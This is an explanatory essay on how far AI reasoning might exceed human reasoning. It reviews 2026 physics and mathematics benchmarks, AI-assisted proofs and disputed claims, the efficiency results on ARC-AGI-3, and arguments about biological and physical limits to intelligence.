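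Einstein also knew that two successful theories conflicted. In special relativity no signal travels faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes giving each theory a starting weight that depends on how many established principles it violates, and applies the method to this case. General relativity looks very unlikely given only the physics of 1900. Once the principles of special relativity are accepted, however, it starts ahead of Newton's gravity, because it violates essentially none of them and Newton's gravity violates at least two. The paper acknowledges that this calculation is a reconstruction made with hindsight. Still, it shows why a theory can seem far-fetched to one reasoner and the obvious next step to another who knows a little more.

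This history is better evidence of room for improvement in reasoning than the falling apple is. Any physicist could see the conflict from 1905 onwards, yet Einstein took ten years to resolve it. A better reasoner might have saved most of those ten years, and perhaps more by finding special relativity earlier, since the theory of electromagnetism, its main ingredient, dates from the 1860s.

### Asking a machine to rediscover relativity

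At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*). Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. El País, in *El test de Einstein* (2026), reports that he expects a system to pass within ten years.

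The test is easier than it sounds because texts from 1911 already include special relativity and Einstein's early thoughts on gravity and acceleration. The machine would therefore start with the conflict between special relativity and Newtonian gravity, which motivated general relativity.

Testing an existing AI model would be simpler, but its training data already contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this matters. The experimenters gave a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) five pairs of rival explanations, three from history and two invented. The model had to pick the explanation in each pair that reinterpreted existing knowledge, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. It was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials with the original names, but scored 48 per cent, about the same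 as guessing, when the names were replaced. Relativity was the only case it still got right every time, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

A fair test therefore requires a model trained on no text about relativity. A few such models exist, but they are small. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, trained on text up to 1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares it with others by how many bits each needs to encode a byte of text (fewer is better). On text from before its cutoff, GPT-1900 needs about 1.46 bits. Llama 3.1, a modern model with 8 billion parameters, needs 0.86 on text from before its own cutoff. The difference in the texts may explain part of the gap. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, which is closer to Hassabis's date.

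If one of these models fails to find general relativity, it may simply be too weak to follow a long argument in physics. GPT-1900 would also have to discover special relativity first. Training a much stronger model on old text alone is difficult because far less text survives from before 1911 than the internet holds today. A success would need careful checking too, because a misdated book, a modern preface or a question that points to the crucial facts could give the answer away. For example, asking the model what a falling man would feel gives it a question that Einstein had to think of himself.

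Other researchers have proposed a stricter protocol, also called the Einstein Test, to deal with some of these problems. A committee would choose the discovery without telling the developers beforehand, and would assemble the knowledge available before it. The machine could then ask for experiments. Human assistants would supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. Otherwise, the machine would have to design its own method. To pass, it would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. This protocol would measure the machine's choice of experiments as well as its reasoning.

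### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid leaked answers altogether by inventing the laws themselves. The British funding agency ARIA did this with five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five rules unlike those on Earth, and ARIA has kept the rules secret to keep them out of training data. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how its system, Albert, used AI models to propose hypotheses, choose experiments, run them on simulated instruments and revise its ideas for up to 24 hours.

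GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and no other model found all five in any of these worlds. These scores are generous, since ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not penalize wrong rules. But scores had risen sharply in the six months before the report appeared in June 2026, so newer models may do better.

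The results count against the idea that AI models can only repeat laws they have already read about. They don't show that a model could find something like general relativity, which replaced physicists' existing framework. Shalyt and colleagues think the hard part of such discoveries is choosing among ideas, because new ones are easy to generate when there are so many possibilities. A physicist has to judge which strange idea is worth years of work, and people seldom write down how they make that judgment. If Shalyt and colleagues are right, having general relativity "under direct consideration" would be the easier part of Einstein's achievement.

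Shalyt and colleagues also suggest using both kinds of test to study why fundamental physics has slowed down. If AI systems could find simple laws in invented worlds, or rediscover relativity from old texts, but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the slowdown might be because the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test. ARIA's results don't yet support that conclusion, because a system that misses two out of five invented laws could easily miss a real one.

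## What have AI systems done in theoretical physics and mathematics?

Rediscovery experiments test a machine on answers that people already know. In 2026 physicists and mathematicians also gave AI systems problems with unpublished answers, and some that nobody had solved. The best systems did extremely well at calculation and proof but were much less reliable at carrying out a whole physics project.

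### Fifty calculations

In about May 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the model got it wrong, but did well enough for Raju and a colleague to start work on a proper test.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, is a set of 50 problems in fields from fluid flow to black holes. The organisers asked specialists for problems from current research, each with an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes, but more often contributors changed part of a calculation from a recent paper so that the published answer no longer applied. A leading expert in the right speciality could solve a typical problem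 without AI in about a day or less. The organisers doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

One problem is to find the Page time, roughly the moment when information starts to come out of a black hole, in a four-dimensional model. A published paper covers a similar five-dimensional model. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care near the points where terms become infinite. Raju, who co-wrote the paper, took about a day to solve the problem. Two of the weaker AI systems copied the five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer.

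The organisers wanted to avoid disputes over whether two formulas were equivalent, so they supplied numerical values and marked only the resulting numbers. Each system got one prompt and no hints. It could write and run programs, and in one version of the test it could also search the web. Most problems had an eight-hour limit.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at first seemed to have solved nearly 90 per cent of the problems. The organisers gave it the experts' solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them. This raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50, so about five of the fifty expert answers had been wrong. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of them, told Kagan-Kans that he now puts one of his old papers through Astra every day, and it finds something to comment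 on in nearly all of them.

The one remaining failure was on a problem that no system solved. It required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it, and the intended answer involved some play on the terms of the question. Each problem cost about $2.30 on average.

These figures have some weaknesses. Each system attempted the set only once, so a second run might differ by a few problems. Without web search, Astra solved 46. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, and the answers may have leaked that way. The organisers rechecked the answers that Astra disagreed with, so they could have missed an error that Astra and an expert had both made. But none of this would make the result poor, since even the first count was close to 90 per cent.

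Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version: "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". This ceiling is a limit of the test, since the maximum score is 50 and every question needs an answer that a specialist has already worked out. A system slightly better than Astra would get about the same score as one a thousand times better, so the test can't measure how much further ability could go. Harder questions are open research problems, so an organiser has no answers to mark them against.

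### Whole projects

Physicists seldom start with a well-defined calculation. They first have to decide what to calculate, by what method, and how to tell whether the result is right. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of this process with 56 tasks that 42 physicists drew from their own research. The physicists reported that the original projects took about 270 days on average. The AI system gets the sort of instructions a supervisor might give at the start of a project, then has to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and hand in both numerical results and a paper.

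An attempt passed if its numbers were correct and its paper met every essential requirement set by the physicist who had done the original project. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts (27.4 per cent). Astra passed 23.2 per cent of its attempts and got the numbers right in only 39.3 per cent.

Physicists then read the 168 attempts that Astra had made at a slightly lower setting. In 48 per cent of the failures, the reasoning was not rigorous enough. For example, Astra would check a result by a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake. In 34 per cent, it lacked the intuition of an experienced physicist, such as a sense of which source of error matters most in an experiment. Few failures came from ignorance of physics or a wrong calculation. The reviewers also found nine attempts that the graders had wrongly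 marked as failures. Correcting these raised the pass rate in that round from 14.9 to 20.2 per cent.

In October, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a narrower field in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*. They took 50 tasks from published papers, mostly about what happens when very short, intense laser pulses hit matter. They first reproduced every published result to make sure the tasks were feasible. They then marked each attempt twice, once on 20 separate pieces of work and once on whether the whole investigation had answered its question.

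Claude Opus 5 was the best of the seven models tested, and it fully answered the question in 32.7 per cent of its attempts. It did so in all three attempts on only 18 per cent of the tasks. Across all seven models, 83 of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 out of 10 for the separate pieces of work still did not fully answer the question. Opus 5 was good at setting up a problem and much weaker at explaining the physical mechanism behind its results. An AI model marked the attempts, and physicists who reviewed a sample of its judgments agreed with about 82 per cent of them.

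The table shows the percentage of calculations solved or projects completed. Settings differ a little between the tests.

| Model | Chandra and colleagues: calculations, with web search | You and colleagues: whole projects | Mao and colleagues: whole projects in laser physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 23.2 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 27.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68 | 0 | not tested |
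| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 9.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7.1 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 2.4 | 19.3 |

Opus 5 scored more than three times as high on one set of projects as on the other, so neither percentage is a general measure of the ability to do physics research. The gap between calculations and projects is too large to attribute to the choice of projects, since Gemini 3.8 Flash solved two-thirds of the calculations but passed no projects.

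Physicists had already completed these projects with the evidence available, so missing data can't explain the failures, and a system with better judgment could have passed. The low scores also don't look like a ceiling, because newer models did much better than earlier ones. Astra passed about three times as many projects as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 by almost as much.

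### Who chooses the question?

When AI systems have contributed to new physics, people have usually chosen the problem. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes an example in which Andrew Strominger and three other physicists were stuck on a conjecture about the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Strominger chose the problem for OpenAI's models because he could state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an unreleased model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent the next week checking the calculations by hand. Strominger said that they might have found the trick on their own the next day, or might never have found it.

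Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, worked in a similar way on a problem about fifty years old. Physicists often do calculations by replacing continuous space with a grid, but this has never worked properly for the weak nuclear force. Craig proposed a way to extend a partial solution from 1998, and Astra led the proof. Peter Woit is usually scathing about AI companies' claims in physics, but he found this one interesting in *AI and Chiral Fermions*. As far as Woit knew, Craig had never published on such grids and had used Astra to supply some of the expertise he lacked.

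Chandra and colleagues think this division of labour reflects what current systems lack. Physicists who find a problem too hard often look for a simpler one that is just as interesting, but the systems are bad at changing direction like this. When asked to suggest problems, they tend to focus on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues base this on their own experience and conversations, and say they can't quantify it. The weakness may also be temporary, but it would explain how a system could be nearly perfect at calculation without having made a major breakthrough in physics.

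### A claimed theory of quantum gravity

On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), that claimed much more. It gives his affiliation as Stanford University's Leinweber Institute for Theoretical Physics, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that he also works for OpenAI. He said that he had worked intensively with Astra and used about 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That is more than ten times as many as Astra used on all fifty TheoPhysEval problems.

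Chandrasekaran starts with two events, one after the other, and takes the region that light from the first can reach and from which light can reach the second. Einstein's equations are easier to solve on the boundary of this region, which consists of paths of light. He solves them there and applies the rules of quantum mechanics to the quantities that remain free. He then joins neighbouring regions by adding up all the possible states of the boundary between them.

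According to the preprint, these sums are always finite. For example, Chandrasekaran gets a finite result for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual approximation gives infinity. He also claims to recover Einstein's equations as the approximation at low energies, and the accepted entropy of a black hole, including a small correction already known from another method. If all this were right, he would have removed the infinities that make the usual method fail near the Planck energy.

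This is the preprint that Oppenheim rejected with his three checks. He thinks that it does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity, and that it fails all three:

- Chandrasekaran does not get the entropy by counting microscopic arrangements. He uses an older argument, which relies on the region having a finite number of independent states, and his proof of that assumes a finite quantity equivalent to what he wants to show.
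- He assumes the symmetry of general relativity as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies his axioms.
- His route back to general relativity depends on an operator for the energy that he never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and compare them with the preprint. They found 21. By their count, Chandrasekaran overcomes one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked every detail of their work, though he thinks the classical part of the preprint looks sound.

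Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Oppenheim supports a rival theory. That is a reason to read his objections carefully, but they concern particular missing steps, which other physicists can look for themselves. Xataka adds that the preprint covers only empty space, relies at one point on an argument described in a footnote as heuristic, and offers nothing measurable at present.

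Woit called the preprint worthless nonsense and a publicity stunt for OpenAI, according to Rzeczpospolita. He said he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity, and none had held up. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the project was interesting and contained work that would once have taken years. He expected that it would have attracted less excitement and less fierce criticism if AI had not been involved.

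Chandrasekaran does not appear to have published a reply to these objections, and nobody has independently confirmed his main claims. The preprint is therefore poor evidence that AI has solved quantum gravity. The month before, while discussing a different project, he said that a human still has to judge whether a result is legitimate or relevant, as quoted in Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

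### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematicians can settle such arguments better by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. An AI system can make any number of mistakes while looking for a proof, as long as the final version passes the kernel's checks.

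Some results are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a map stretches or shrinks volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo it. A single counterexample would refute it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified it.

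In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It says it has shown that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down in this way, and its official statement allows four kinds of solution. Two would show that a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps flowing smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. The other two would show that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force like the one in OpenAI's claimed result.

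Scientific American reported that this solves the problem as written, though many experts imagine the problem without the force and may see its use as a loophole. The approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI has published a formal proof, and Chandra and colleagues count the problem among those that AI agents have solved. Nobody knows whether the method can work without the force, or whether an ordinary fluid can break down in this way when no force is applied.

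The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Riemann studied a function closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. He conjectured that all the points where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. In August 2026 Claude improved on a partial result about these zeros. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of a request to prove the full hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was no path from approaches like these to a full proof.

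On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof he had developed with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains its main mathematics library, certified it using several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, which certifies "both the statement and the proof". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* adds that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

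The joint statement certifies the proof of the classical hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its prize. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Maynard was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

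A computer can check a proof, but people must still judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, and described the result as part of another Clay prize problem. Physicists use this kind of theory for the nuclear forces but had never defined it rigorously in four dimensions. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit replies that OpenAI has proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement explicitly excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. OpenAI had also claimed a "unified completion" of the standard model. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this theory has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the standard model, and even a perfect Lean proof would not answer either objection.

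### What changes for quantum gravity?

The Riemann hypothesis defeated brilliant people for more than 160 years before it was settled in November 2026, without any new measurement. Until then, someone could have argued from those failures that perhaps no mind could settle it, as people now argue about quantum gravity, and they would have been wrong. The mathematical results therefore weaken one of the four readings of the failure in physics, that no reasoner could find the theory, and make it more plausible that the problem is hard mainly for humans.

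How much more plausible this becomes depends partly on why the proofs succeeded. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before it reached its partial result in August, and no person could write 17 million lines of Lean. AI systems may have succeeded more because they could do more work than because they had better ideas. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas. He told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. His first impression of Alpöge's proof was that it worked quite differently. Success through either more work or better ideas counts if intelligence means capability, but a proof that takes an enormous search is less impressive if intelligence means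 efficiency.

None of these results includes a new observation, so physicists may still be held back by a lack of data. The results also have no bearing on whether a theory of quantum gravity would be of much practical use. They do make it more likely that AI systems could help finish the candidate theories, at least where a physicist can turn the gaps into definite calculations.

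## Are human minds already close to the best possible reasoner?

In arguing against much more intelligent machines, François Chollet suggests that smart people already learn from experience nearly as well as any mind could. In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, though sometimes only after an enormous search. Chollet's claim is about efficiency rather than capability, so it could still be true despite these results.

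### A ball that can only get rounder

Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes the central passage of Chollet's posts from March 2026 and argues against it. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it measures how well a mind turns experience into skill. In his view, people who imagine an AI with an IQ of 10,000 are picturing a tower that can always get taller. He compares greater intelligence instead to a rounder ball, which more polishing barely changes once it is nearly round. He grants that smart people have not quite reached the bound and that machines will think faster and remember more, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

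The conclusion that machines have little room to improve on people needs four premises:

- Intelligence is the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into skill.
- There is a best possible efficiency.
- Smart people are already close to it.
- Tools can supply most of the speed and memory that people lack.

A learner's efficiency at a task can be defined as the smallest number of observations that any learner could need, divided by the number that this learner needs. Efficiency then has a maximum of 1, because a set of observations contains only so much information, but it doesn't follow that people are close to that maximum. If a person who needs 100 observations has an efficiency of 0.9, she is near the limit and could at best have managed with 90, whereas if her efficiency is 0.1, she could have managed with 10. Only evidence can show which figure is closer to the truth.

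The answer also depends on the tasks. Towell relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every possible problem, with all problems counted equally. A method that does well on some problems must therefore do worse on others. He thinks that human minds suit the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few allies and rivals, and suit other problems badly. The theorem alone can't establish this, because real problems have many regularities and are nothing like an equal mix of all possible ones. But calling human minds "close to the bound" does mean little without specifying which tasks count.

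### Learning a game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a fairly direct test of how efficiently people and machines learn. The test, also called ARC-AGI-3, is a set of computer games that Chollet helped to design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, so a player needs only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

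The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and thinking does not count as an action. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and an AI system takes a larger number, a, it gets

(h / a)²

of the credit. A system that takes 80 actions where people take 40 therefore gets a quarter. *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI system for playing the games, explains that later levels count for more. The score can't go above 100 per cent, however few actions the system needs.

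According to *VISTA* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. So when the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it doesn't mean that everyone can. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of players did. It therefore reflects ordinary people who succeeded, not the best players.

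In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another. In the second setup, at its highest level of effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The result suggests that the typical successful human player is at most about half as efficient as the best possible player of these games. The true figure may be much lower, because Astra could also be far from the best possible player.

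This counts against the idea that people are close to the bound, but it doesn't settle the matter. Chollet wrote about smart people, and the best players may have done far better than the median. The foundation paid players a bonus for each game they finished, with no mention of a reward for using fewer moves. Astra also had a vast amount of training before it saw the games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that earlier models had probably practised on many puzzles like those in the test's two previous versions, because Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour code in its reasoning without being told about it.

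By Chollet's 2019 standard, intelligence can be compared fairly only between systems with the same built-in knowledge and practice. Nobody can give a person Astra's training, so people may still be closer than Astra to the optimality bound over a lifetime of learning. But that matters less to someone who wants to know what machines could achieve, because a trained machine can already learn an unfamiliar game from about half the experience a typical person needs.

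Counting actions also leaves out money and energy. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for its own tests. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game, plus $5 if they finished, and it estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

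### Notes and memory

The two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games) differ in what Astra can keep from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so Astra can keep using its earlier work. The table gives Astra's scores in per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: notes only | Provider Adapter: reasoning kept |
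|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra generally does better with more effort when it has only its notes, but effort makes almost no difference when it keeps its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

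Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have pointed to Astra's reliance on special software for its top score. That is a fair objection when ranking models from different companies, and ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for that. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

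Results from other setups are hard to compare with either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 100 per cent for a system called Tycho, but its developers reported the score themselves and used the public games, which anyone can study beforehand. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on hidden games for a system limited to one graphics processor and nine hours, with no internet connection. According to its title, perception, not planning, governs results on the test. If so, part of the difference between systems' scores has little to do with reasoning.

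The Standard harness gives Astra something like a notebook, but even at maximum effort Astra was still 36 points behind. Results from a model may not apply to people, but this is some evidence against the premise that tools can make up for a poor memory.

Towell makes the same objection about people. He uses an estimate that a person can think about roughly seven things at once. She can write down 500 variables, but she must still compare them a few at a time. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven variables out of 500, so checking one group per second would take her about 47 million years. Some patterns don't appear in any group of seven. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when an odd number of eight switches are up. If each switch is up or down at random, someone who can see only seven of them learns nothing about whether the lamp is on.

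Towell's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of their many parts. He thinks it finds patterns that people could never find piece by piece. But someone with a pencil can solve the lamp problem by counting the switches one at a time, and the computers that run AlphaFold also work in small steps. In principle, a person could do AlphaFold's calculations by hand, though it would take much longer than a lifetime. The example supports Towell's claim that a larger working memory is a practical advantage, but not his stronger claim that some patterns are out of reach for any mind that works piece by piece.

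Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built. But if AI systems count as tools, his premise about tools becomes trivial. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could then match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. To avoid this, they compare machines with experts who have only the technology of 2010.

### Could people understand anything?

Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that something similar is true of explanation. A mind that can invent, criticise and improve explanations can in principle understand anything that any mind can. People have this ability and chimpanzees don't, and Deutsch thinks there is no further step of the same kind above us. On his view, a superintelligence could think faster and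 remember more, but it could not have an idea that people could never grasp.

The comparison with computers supports only part of this argument. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of a chess program without understanding why its moves were good. Deutsch's argument also requires that humans can understand anything that any mind could. That is plausible, since people have learned to use ideas as strange as quantum superposition, but nobody has proved it.

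Even if he is right, differences in speed and memory alone could be enormous in practice. Suppose a machine wrote a correct proof 17 million lines long. A mathematician who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to read it once. A mind that thought exactly as Einstein did, but a thousand times faster, could do the ten years of thinking that led to general relativity in less than four days. A person who would need 10,000 years to understand an idea will die before she understands it, even if she could understand it in principle.

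### Why evolution did not go further

Biology provides another argument that people are near a limit. Greater intelligence helped our ancestors, so natural selection would presumably have produced more of it if it could have done so without serious drawbacks. On this argument, human intelligence rose until any further increase would have done more harm than good to our ancestors' chances of surviving and having children.

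*The Limits of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, describes the drawbacks of a large brain. The brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy that the body spends at rest. In newborns the figure is 65 per cent. A bigger head is also harder to fit through the birth canal. In a bigger brain, signals have further to travel. Thicker nerve fibres carry them faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster.

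Thinner nerve fibres would save space and energy, but they are unreliable. A nerve cell sends a signal by opening tiny valves in its surface, and heat alone can open a valve at random. In a thick fibre, the many other valves keep one random opening from setting off a signal. A fibre only about 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few valves that a single random opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that the thinnest fibres in the brain probably send about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do, and expects diminishing returns instead.

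Natural selection stops short of the best possible reasoning, at the point where the next improvement would no longer increase the number of offspring. For humans, that point depended on the conditions our ancestors lived in. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 10 per cent larger would increase the body's resting energy use by about 2 per cent, or some 30 kilocalories a day. That could matter in a famine, but today a bite of bread would supply it. Our ancestors also had no more offspring for being good at quantum gravity. And selection could only modify the parts that animals already had, whereas engineers can start again with a different design.

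The biologist Gerhard Roth offers some evidence that the basic design of brains is hard to improve. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different brains, but the circuits they use for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement. Since evolution reached the same solution in such different animals, there may be little room to improve on it. That would be a limit on what can be built out of nerve cells, and we could infer little from it about machines.

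### What limits a computer

Computers aren't limited, as human brains are, by the size of the birth canal or the need to find food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains, at ARC Prize's figure of 20 watts each. Its signals travel more than a million times faster than those in the fastest nerves. But a computer may need far more energy than a brain to do the same thinking, which would offset some of its advantage in power.

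Genewein and colleagues list the limits that any machine would still face. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, so a machine running on a brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An experiment on a living organism can't finish before the organism responds, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the experiment.

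Mathematics also sets limits. If a problem consists of yes-or-no choices and the only way to solve it is to try every combination, each additional choice doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, so the returns on speed diminish severely. But Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often describe the worst case. In practice, a good approximate answer may take far less computation.

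None of these limits is at the level of human ability, and Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to work out from them whether a superintelligence could, for example, stop people ageing. In the near future, machines are more likely to be held back by a shortage of chips, electricity or useful training data, or because each improvement takes much more computation than the last.

### Speed, memory and copies

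Genewein and colleagues also list what machines can do that brains can't, and these advantages grow as computers improve:

- They can take in and produce information much faster. A language model can already read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, either by running each step more quickly or by running more steps at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
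- They can move to a better computer while keeping what they know.
- Engineers can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly. One copy can replay what another saw and did, and identical copies can combine the changes that learning makes to each of them.

A surgeon who has practised for thirty years can't pass her skill on to a student in an afternoon, but a machine with the same skill could be copied a thousand times by the next morning if there were enough computers to run the copies. Sharing still has limits, and Genewein and colleagues warn that records of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn how to make good decisions.

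These differences could also be a weakness. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, simple ideas because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can absorb everything may not need such ideas and so may never form them. Towell similarly thinks that our small working memory makes us good at abstraction. Machines may learn some of our abstractions from training on human writing, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

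Genewein and colleagues call a plateau near human ability unlikely, but their claim is mainly about large groups of AI systems. More copies of a system don't make any one copy more intelligent, and nobody yet knows how best to organise millions of them. Copies of the same model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake.

Still, the number of copies could grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together multiply the useful computation available for AI by about ten every year. If that continued for ten years, there could be more than eight billion copies for every one that can run today. They think this growth could continue only with a great deal of further investment, but even without that investment, they expect the computing cost of a given task to fall at least fourfold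 a year. A task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. More advanced models might need more computation, which would use up much of that gain.

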